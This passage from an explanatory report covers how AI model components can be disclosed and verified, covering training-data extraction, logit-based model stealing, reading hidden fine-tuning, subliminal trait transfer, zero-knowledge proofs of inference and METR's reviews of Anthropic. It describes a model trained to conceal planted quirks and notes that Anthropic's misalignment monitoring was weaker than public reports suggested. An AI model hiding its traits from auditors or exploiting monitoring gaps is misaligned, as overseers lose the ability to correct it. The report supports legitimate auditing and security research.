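| The module alone | Very little, because the module cannot run | The network's dimensions |
| The module and its private core | What the module does and how | Most of the model's commercial value |
| The module and a public core | What the module adds to the core | Any advantage from a private core, and clues about the module's training data |
| Behaviour only | Results on chosen inputs | Some facts about the network, and answers that a rival can train on |

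A public core suits a hospital that wants to protect its patient records, but it suits a leading AI developer much less because the core is the developer's main product. A public core also makes the module easier to analyse. A FlexOlmo expert starts as a copy of public weights, so a recipient can subtract those weights from the expert's and see how training on the private data changed them.

### Recovering training data from shared weights

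Shi and colleagues tested whether someone could extract that data. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave a model the first 32 tokens of each, and had it write the next 256. They made ten attempts per document and counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the collection | 0.1% |
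| Model trained further on the collection | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, to check the method | 60% |

The public model's 0.1% probably came from documents whose openings allow only one continuation. The researchers chose mathematics because it was their smallest collection and its expert was trained on it three times, so they expect lower rates for the other collections. A recipient of a single expert could run it without the rest, so 1.6% is a better guide to the risk than 0.7%. Extraction at that rate matters little for web pages about mathematics, but it could expose 160 of every 10,000 patient records at a hospital, although the attacker would need to know how each record began.

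For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the weights. This technique is hard to apply to a whole expert. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for training experts this way, protects only one layer in each stage of training. Protecting several layers would require separate stages, and the privacy losses would add up. Differential privacy also hides only individual records, so a recipient could still discover that a module had learned from virology papers.

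A rival may not need the original documents. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public texts that would have a similar effect on a model. Their method measures how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. It then computes how training on each public text would change the weights from before fine-tuning, and picks texts whose combined effect points in the same direction as the fine-tuning change.

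Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four categories, then used a method based on changes in the model's last layer to choose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, which the fine-tuned model labelled. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the chosen passages gave 60%, random ones 40% and the real data 88%. A rival could therefore recover much of the data's value without seeing any of it. The method would need adapting for FlexOlmo, whose data owners leave the last layer frozen.

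### Reading the subject of hidden training

The subject of a model's extra training is easier to discover. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's, averaged the results and translated them into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the web texts were unrelated to baking.

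An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these clues and could also put five questions to both models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent worked this out from the clues alone.

The traces came from narrow training. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or none. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakened the traces, and the agents mostly failed when it made up half of the data. GRAM modules sometimes learn from general text, which might hide their subjects in the same way.

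However, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs less access because it compares only the two models' logits. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then finds which tokens appear most often across these lists. It worked much better than the activation method, even when two thirds of the training text was unrelated.

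The method also found words related to at least a third of the 52 quirks planted in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was further trained to conceal them. One quirk was a belief that AI systems that grade recipes prefer those with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and "chocolate" was among the top tokens. In an earlier contest to uncover the same quirks, some teams of human auditors failed after tens of hours of work.

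In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. So far they have shown this in two proof-of-concept settings.

These methods create a conflict between secrecy and auditing, because a developer may not want rivals to learn what its withheld module is for, while an auditor may need to know. Kocher and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first steps in any audit.

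### Comparing versions with and without a module

In the running example, testing the model with the module on and then off gives the most convincing evidence about the module, but it also leaks the most withheld information. The basic reason, given in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), is that if two models differ only in whether they learned from certain data, the difference between them encodes information about that data.

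Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, exploit this with a formula that exaggerates the difference. For each possible next token, they compute

score = probability without the data × (probability with the data ÷ probability without the data)^w

where w is greater than 1. Suppose the developer lets someone query its model with the virology module on and off, and the next word could be "cell" or "capsid", the protein shell of a virus:

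| | "cell" | "capsid" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the module off | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Probability with the module on | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Score when w is 2 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Both versions consider "cell" the more likely word. Only the comparison reveals that the module's training data favoured "capsid".

To test the method, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several datasets, then fine-tuned fresh copies without a tenth of the data. An attacker who knew the first half of each removed passage tried to reproduce the second half exactly. The table gives the success rates on WMDP, the collection about hazardous knowledge:

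| Model | Only the version without the data | Only the version with the data | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The version without the data was never trained on the removed passages, so better removal would not have prevented the attack. Confining a subject more cleanly to one module may even help the attacker, because the difference between the two versions then contains less about anything else. The attack gained less when the original model had memorised most of the data, because querying that model alone already worked well.

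How much it matters if someone reconstructs a module's training data depends on what the data contains. Virology papers are mostly public, so a developer might not mind if someone reconstructed a few. A cybersecurity module trained on unpublished reports of software flaws would be much more sensitive.

The two versions could go to different recipients. If the auditor receives logits from the core alone and the rival receives logits from the core with the cybersecurity module on, each disclosure might be acceptable on its own, but together they could isolate the module's effect by comparing their logits. The developer therefore has to keep track of what all its recipients could learn together, including from versions it released years ago.

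### Traits that pass between related models

A rival that has the developer's core could also train that core on the hidden model's answers, and it might learn more than the answers appear to contain. Models can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model with a favourite animal wrote data with no explicit references to the animal. A second model trained on this data came to share the preference. One explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs also moves its weights towards the other's.

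The original researchers found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was much weaker than between models with the same base. They trained small Pythia models on number sequences from a model that favoured a particular animal, and counted a run as a success if the new model favoured that animal more than any comparison model did. When both models had the same base, 97% of runs succeeded, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the bases had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of runs succeeded, and the probability typically rose by 0.8 points.

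A shared core would therefore make this kind of leak more likely, but withholding the core would not always prevent it. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models with the same base when the second model learned from the first model's full next-token probabilities instead of its text.

It is unclear how serious the risk is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depended heavily on the settings of the small adapters used in training and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but their experiments cover only preferences for animals, trees and colours, and a rival would care more about skill at finding flaws. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors and some very simple capabilities also passed between models.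 It also identifies a transferred trait from the change in a model's weights, using the base model to translate the change into words. Someone with the core can therefore read an adapter that would otherwise be hard to interpret.

### What queries reveal about the network

Queries can reveal some of a model's weights even when its developer discloses only its behaviour. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The last layer turns a fairly short list of numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If the list had only three numbers, any fourth set of logits would generally be a combination of the first three. An attacker can therefore find the length of the list, called the model's width, by collecting sets of logits until each new one is a combination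 of earlier ones. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

The attack has not progressed to deeper layers. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that a better method would not change this, because many networks that differ below the last layer produce exactly the same outputs. In a small artificial network, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix without affecting any output, so no set of queries could recover those numbers. Khilar has not proved that the same limit applies to realistic models, but the result suggests that behavioural disclosure leaves most of a network's weights hidden.

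### Reducing the leak

The methods of Kocher and colleagues and Wu and colleagues need logits or weights, so a developer could disclose only coarser information, such as the model's chosen words or a final test score. But the auditor would then lose one of the better tools for finding hidden training. As a compromise, the developer could add noise to the logits, which protects some secrets better than others. In Khilar's tests, noise made the recovered last layer less accurate, but the attack still found the correct width at every noise level.

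The developer of a mixture-of-experts model could disclose which experts the router chose while keeping the experts themselves secret. An auditor could use these records to check whether virology questions still reach the experts that are supposed to handle them. But in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from the choice of experts alone, so routing records from customers' conversations would be almost as sensitive as the conversations.

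Routing records also leak information about training data. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether a model's fine-tuning data had included a given document. For one model, an attack using only output probabilities recognised 86.9% of the scientific papers the model had trained on, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding the routing records raised this to 95.3%. Blurring the records reduced the extra leak only by making them less accurate, which would also make them less useful to an auditor.

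A query limit that allowed an audit for rare failures could also allow the leak, if each answer came with its logits. Such an audit may need 1,000 tests, and Kocher and colleagues suggest 1,000 short texts as a reasonable default for their method. The developer could instead forbid querying both versions on the same text, but that would make it harder for the auditor to tell what removing the module had changed.

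Inspection on the developer's premises avoids many of these problems. The auditor can run both versions, examine the logits and even the weights, and leave with only the agreed figures. But inspection takes time and makes the auditor less independent, since the auditor has to work on the developer's schedule and machines, as the investigators at OpenAI did for six days. It is also a poor way to disclose the model to the rival, whose engineers would remember what they saw. A developer may therefore reasonably give the auditor supervised access to the core and the rival only a demonstration of what the model can do.

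## Proving that the disclosed component is the one in use

Clifton and co-authors suggested that advanced AI systems might avoid conflict by letting others inspect copies of themselves. A reader asked how the recipient would know that the copy was genuine. One co-author called this an important question and knew of no research on how one agent could get good evidence that it had another's real code. The co-authors had assumed that advanced systems might solve the practical problems, but such systems might also find new ways to deceive each other. Another reader suggested that a trusted third party could run the system and vouch for it.

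An auditor who tests a model for virology knowledge also needs to verify that the tested model is the one in use. Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution environments can all help, but each requires the auditor to trust something different.

### Commitments

To commit to its weights, a developer runs them through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string, so publishing it ties the developer to one file:

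commitment = hash(weights, long random number)

The random number preserves secrecy. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the hidden model was a copy of a public one could check by hashing the public model and comparing the strings.

A developer can also commit to a model's weights in a way that lets it reveal one part later. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With 1,024 blocks, this takes ten rounds. To prove that a block belongs to the model, the developer reveals the block and ten other hashes, one from each round, and the auditor recomputes the root.

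The auditor has to trust only the hash function. But a commitment alone doesn't show what the weights do or whether anyone is running them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can connect a test result to the committed weights without revealing them. The developer first writes the computation as equations in whole numbers that only the correct answer can satisfy. For rounded division, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use

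2 × number + divisor = 2 × divisor × answer + remainder

where the remainder must be at least 0 and less than twice the divisor. To prove that 7 ÷ 2 rounds up to 4, the developer has to satisfy 16 = 4 × answer + remainder, with a remainder from 0 to 3. An answer of 4 works, with a remainder of 0. An answer of 3 would need a remainder of 4, which the rule forbids.

A language model requires a vast number of these equations. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion numbers that the developer must commit to when a model with 32 billion weights processes 16,384 tokens.

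Checking each equation would take the auditor at least as long as running the model. The developer therefore encodes the numbers in polynomials and commits to those. In simplified form, if all the equations hold, two polynomials are identical, and if even one equation fails, they differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so the auditor compares them at a single random point. If that point comes from a set of 2¹²⁴ numbers, a false claim passes with a probability of at most about

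1,000,000 ÷ 2¹²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹⁰⁴

The developer must not know the point before it commits. Software usually computes the point from a hash of the commitments, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer. The developer also uses random numbers to mask the few values the auditor sees, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

The auditor must trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer or its hardware. Some systems also require trust that whoever generated their secret random numbers in advance then destroyed them. One version of the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues uses numbers from a public procedure with over 75 participants, which is secure if at least one participant was honest.

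### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed their 2024 system, ZkAudit, to replace three existing ways of auditing a secret model. A developer could publish its data and weights, which would end the secrecy. It could hire a third party that both sides trusted with trade secrets, but such a party is hard to find. Or it could use multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result without revealing their data to each other. The researchers estimated that training one small image network this way, with protection against dishonest participants, might require 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in data transfer fees.

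ZkAudit covers the model's history from training data to audit:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example and uses a public source of randomness to set the training order.
2. It trains the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each batch, covering the prediction, the gradients and the change in the weights.
3. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
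4. A user sends an audit function F, which can be any computation on the data and weights.
5. The developer publishes the value of F(data, weights) with a proof that it computed F correctly. This proof also recomputes the hash of the weights, so the developer has to use the weights that came out of training.

F could check whether the training data contains a copyrighted work, or whether a social media company's recommender system suppresses certain posts. For the virology claim, F could count how many papers from the auditor's list are in the training data. A count of zero would be good evidence that the developer had filtered out those papers, but the model could still have learned virology from other texts.

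Training was harder to prove than prediction because it depends on very small changes to the weights, which crude rounding can wipe out. Rounding to the nearest number instead of always rounding down improved accuracy by up to 11%. More precise arithmetic increased the time needed to prove one training step on a single image from 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision to 328 seconds at the highest, though checking a proof took only about 10 milliseconds.

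Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit with ZkAudit at as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against someone manipulating the training data before the developer commits to it.

### Proving what a language model wrote

Proofs for language models have mostly covered inference, meaning the use of a trained model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving took 341 times as long as simply running the model for 1,024 tokens, and 249 times as long for 2,048 tokens.

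Anthropic released a faster system called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can use such proofs to commit to a model and then show that each response came from it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the FlashProve team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and the commitment could serve roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives the overhead as 71 to 93 times the prefill time, the time the model needs to read a text in one pass.

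By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. This would suit a multiple-choice virology exam, where each answer is a single letter. At 110 tokens a second, proving the answers to 1,000 questions would take about 2.6 hours if each question were 1,024 tokens long. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but its test is looser than checking that each token was the model's most likely choice.

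The claim made to the rival is much harder to prove this way. In principle, the developer could prove that its committed model had produced an input that takes control of a published program, while keeping the input secret to avoid giving away a working attack. But the proof would have to cover the program's behaviour as well as the model's, and a model may write far more than 1,024 tokens before it finds a flaw.

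### Proofs about a slightly different model

FlashProve also proves the behaviour of a slightly different model from the one customers would normally use. Language models usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly between machines. But a proof needs arithmetic with exactly one correct result, so FlashProve uses a whole-number version of the model. Solberg reports that in tests on two sets of text, this version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An exam result for the whole-number version may be a good guide to the original, but the proof covers the original only if the two are the same.

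The developer could instead give customers the whole-number version. Solberg designed Sable for this purpose, and its proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model, and such a request costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. The whole-number version matched the original's most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. But in tests on two other models, the whole-number versions' exam scores were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals' scores.

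Sable leaves out the masking step, so its proofs reveal some information about the model's internal numbers. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, or perhaps an auditor who needs only a limited number of proofs.

Song took a different approach in FlashProve-Next, which leaves the product's own arithmetic unchanged. The developer commits to a record of the computation behind a response and then proves only randomly selected pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding errors. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability

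(1 − σ)^k

Song wants the chance of accepting a bad response to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰ even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, so each attempt must succeed with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁴. This takes 105 samples if σ is 0.5 and 691 if σ is 0.1. With the larger number of samples, the whole proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

FlashProve-Next's default threshold is 0.5, so it can accept a response when operations that account for just under half of the compute are outside the permitted range, or when just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. This may be adequate for customers checking that they are getting the model they paid for, since a provider that substituted a cheaper one would usually change most of the computation. It is less adequate for the claim that a model refuses to break into computers, because a few tokens can make the difference between refusing and complying.

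FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model of 0.6 billion weights, using a weaker setting with fewer samples, and checking the proof took 10.76 seconds. Another program checks a narrower kind of proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song also aims to hide the architecture, including the number of layers and the routing between experts, which FlashProve makes public, but hiding the differences between types of architecture remains future work. Song has also not fully proved that the fast version is zero-knowledge.

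| System | Largest model in its main tests | Time to prove, relative to running the model | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 249–341 times, on a smaller model | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active | 71–93 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 41–50 times | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights for a full proof | About 103 times | Yes, though the proof of secrecy is incomplete |

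These ratios use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable. All of them are too high for a developer to prove every response without much more computation. Song suggests that developers commit to every response but prove only 1% of them, chosen at random afterwards, which would roughly double the computation required.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that cuts the developer's computing time much further, from minutes to milliseconds. The developer commits to every activation behind an answer. The auditor picks a random output neuron, checks its value against the neurons that feed into it, moves to one of those at random, and repeats the check back to the input. In the paper's experiments, this always detected a model that behaved very differently from the committed one. But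 the method offers a weaker guarantee than a full proof, and it reveals some of the model's weights and activations.

### Proving a test result or a training run

An auditor may need proof of a test result more than proof of individual replies. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a procedure for this:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable results.
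2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on those texts and proves the result.

The order matters because a developer that knew the texts in advance could adjust the model to suit them. For the virology claim, the auditor could choose recent papers and require the model's loss on them to be above some level.

For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so they have not produced a complete proof for a 13-billion-weight model. The architecture is public in their system.

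zkLLMPoT proves how well a finished model performs, not how the developer trained it, although its name refers to a "proof of training". Proving the training itself takes much more computation. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network of about 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. The network that Roland and colleagues trained with removable modules was about 80 times larger than that image network.

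Fine-tuning with small adapters is quicker to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that VeriLoRA took 44.7 seconds to prove fine-tuning on 64 tokens with a model of 13 billion weights. To check the virology claim, the auditor has to test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, and Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens for that test. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, VeriLoRA would take about four days to prove a test that long, which a developer might accept for an annual audit but not for every update.

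### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment avoids most of this overhead by relying on hardware instead of a mathematical proof. The chip isolates a program so that even the machine's owner cannot read the program's memory. It computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs this hash with a key from the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If the program also hashes the weights and includes the result in its signed report, the auditor can compare that hash with the developer's commitment.

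In measurements cited by Song, this protection reduced an H100's throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The program can use the model's normal arithmetic and write replies of any length. It can also fine-tune the model, so an auditor could run the whole virology test inside the environment and take away only the score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) demonstrated the approach by running audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, using a design for model providers and auditors that do not trust each other. The sealed box that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed for conditional disclosure would probably need similar hardware.

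The main objection is that the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking information through side channels, such as the timing of its operations. A fault in any of these could undermine every audit that used the chip, and the auditor might be unable to detect it.

Song also objects that this approach ties the auditor to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU chips. That may be too strong, because noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a Google system from November 2025 that uses protected environments on both AMD processors and TPUs. Google gives a machine its credentials only after comparing the machine's signed report with internal reference values. This may protect Google's service well, but an outside auditor would need reference values that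 someone outside Google could check. A developer that designs its own chips also has a conflict of interest, because the auditor must rely on hardware from the company under audit.

| Tool | What it can establish | What the auditor has to trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The weights have not changed | The hash function | One computation per set of weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation on the committed weights gave this result | The cryptography and the checking software | Tens to hundreds of times the cost of running the model |
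| Trusted execution environment | A stated program ran on a protected chip | The chip's manufacturer and design | About 3–15% of throughput |

Trusted hardware is currently the practical choice for a confidential audit of a large model. A zero-knowledge proof is better when the two sides cannot agree on a hardware manufacturer, as may happen between rivals in different countries, or when the result must convince people who were not involved in the audit.

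### What modular design adds

These tools all work on models without separate modules. For example, a developer could prove an ordinary model's score on a virology exam while keeping every weight secret. This weakens the original case for modular design, which DiGiovanni and Clifton based on the risk that an AI system might have to share all its parameters to prove one fact. In the earlier war example, B could prove its strength without exposing its weak point even if its army were not modular, provided it could express "strength" as a computation on committed data.

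Modular design lets the developer prove which parts of the network contributed to a reply. With an ordinary network, the developer could not even state this. Unlike an exam result, proof that the virology module was off applies to the reply in question, whatever the customer asked.

Giving a module its own commitment also connects inspection to use. For example, after examining the cybersecurity module on the developer's premises, an auditor can hash the weights they examined and recognise the same module in later proofs. A developer could use a tree of hashes to commit to part of an ordinary network in the same way, but an arbitrary block of weights usually has no distinct function to examine.

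### A commitment for each module

The following design is hypothetical and untested. It uses the network by Roland and colleagues, which has a core and four modules.

The developer makes a separate commitment to the core and to each module. It also publishes the program that combines them, without the weights, and hashes the program and the five commitments together:

model commitment = hash(program, core, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp)

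where each subject stands for the commitment to that module. For each reply, the developer states which switches were on and proves this claim: "There are weights that match the published commitments, and running them in the published program, with these switches and this prompt, gives this reply." The auditor sees the commitments, program, switches, prompt and reply. The weights and activations stay hidden.

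When the virology switch is off, the proof does not require the virology weights. The auditor can test the core and the cybersecurity module together, record their commitments, and later confirm that customers are using the same combination.

The auditor doesn't need a proof for every reply. The developer could commit to all its replies for a month, after which the auditor would choose some at random. If the virology module had been on for 1% of the replies to the general public, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

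1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The developer could not then give a valid proof that the module had been off for that reply. The auditor would also need to confirm that the list of replies was complete, for example by comparing it with replies customers had received.

Separate commitments would also make updates faster. Liang and colleagues found that committing took 124–142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, recommitting to the whole network of 800 million weights would take about 100–114 seconds, while recommitting to a single module of 49 million weights would take 6 or 7. The time saved is trivial here but would matter for a model a thousand times larger. The auditor would still have to repeat any test that involved the updated module.

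The program could also limit a hidden module's influence, such as by capping its change to each logit at 0.8, as in the earlier example. A proof that the program ran correctly would then show that the cap was applied, so the auditor would not need to see the module or trust the developer to enforce the cap.

The design reveals the number of modules and which ones ran, whereas FlashProve-Next is meant to keep this kind of information secret. A developer that objects to revealing all the switches could prove only that the virology switch was off. It could also pad the modules to disguise their sizes.

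Researchers have already built some of the necessary pieces. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately and uses commitments to link the proofs, and a similar method might link a core to its modules. FlashProve and Sable both handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Trusted hardware could support a version that needs less computation, in which the protected program reports the hash of every module it loads.

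### What the proof leaves open

A proof of this kind shows that a stated computation ran on committed weights, but not that the auditor chose a good test. A developer could correctly prove that its model scored 25% on a multiple-choice virology exam, no better than guessing, and the model might still recover the knowledge after an hour of fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for use.

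The proof also cannot show that the weights are of the kind the developer claims. "Virology" in the model commitment is only a label, and the core may hold much of the virology knowledge, so proving that the module was off does not prove that the knowledge was absent. The auditor still has to test the core under elicitation. A rival should also be cautious about claims of scale. Song cites research showing that a model may do much less useful computation than its size suggests, even when its output demonstrably comes from a large set of committed weights.

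The developer also has to express the claim as a computation, which is particularly hard for claims about values because they cover situations that nobody has listed. And the software must prove the statement people think it proves. The FlashProve team used Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

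Proofs of training could eventually provide better evidence about what a module contains. Using an approach like ZkAudit's, a developer could commit to its labelled training texts and prove how often virology papers had updated the core. The auditor could then check the labels with an audit function instead of trusting the module's name. Such proofs take too much computation for a large language model, and even a complete record of training would show only which texts the core had learned from, not how much virology it could work out from the rest of biology.

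## What auditors, regulators and rivals can check today

Proofs and trusted hardware can let people check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets. Most outside checks today instead depend on people whom the developer chooses, or is legally required, to let in, and what it can safely show them depends on who they are.

An auditor needs enough evidence to support a conclusion that others will rely on. It might leak what it sees, and its staff might later work for a competitor, but it can sign a confidentiality agreement. It cannot compel anything unless a law backs it.

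A regulator needs evidence that can justify a decision, such as keeping a model off the market, and survive a challenge in court. It can demand access, but developers may worry that officials will leak secrets or favour companies from their own country.

A rival needs a reason to change its own plans, and it benefits from any information that leaks. It normally can't compel disclosure, though a party to a lawsuit can ask a court to do so. The University of Oxford's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes how the health insurer UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about an algorithm called nH Predict. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce internal documents, including some on the workings of its AI review board. A developer can't use this route just to find out how strong a competitor is.

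### What METR found in Anthropic's private reports

METR, a nonprofit in California that tests the most advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic publishes these with some passages removed and lets METR read more. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.)

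Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have found out.

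Anthropic had the right to veto this review. A veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers cannot know how many unfavourable ones the company has blocked. Anthropic removed nothing from this one, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. But the review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report.

Developers can have safety reasons as well as competitive ones to withhold such details. Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model could learn about them.

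An auditor also needs to see how a developer reached its result. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument used a survey of staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. A cryptographic proof that Anthropic had added up the survey answers correctly would not have revealed most of these problems.

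### A third party that sees everything

The strongest alternative to modular design is to let a trusted third party see the whole model, and much of the company, and publish only its conclusions. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators should see it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's staff and can publish without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

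Letting a third party examine the whole network avoids most of the difficulties with disclosing components. Nobody has to locate the virology knowledge in one module, and the developer has no hidden part that could overturn the result. The third party can also follow up on surprises and look at things outside the network, such as how well the monitoring works. These examinations can start now with ordinary models, whereas Anthropic has not put GRAM's removable modules into any product.

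METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. By comparison, three researchers spent six days on the outside investigation at OpenAI.

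METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that progress on an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the conclusion depended heavily on the rest of the evidence.

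Readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR had agreed to keep the information confidential, but anything it published would also reach rivals.

METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is valuable because readers, like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, need to know that something is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that no redactions had been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

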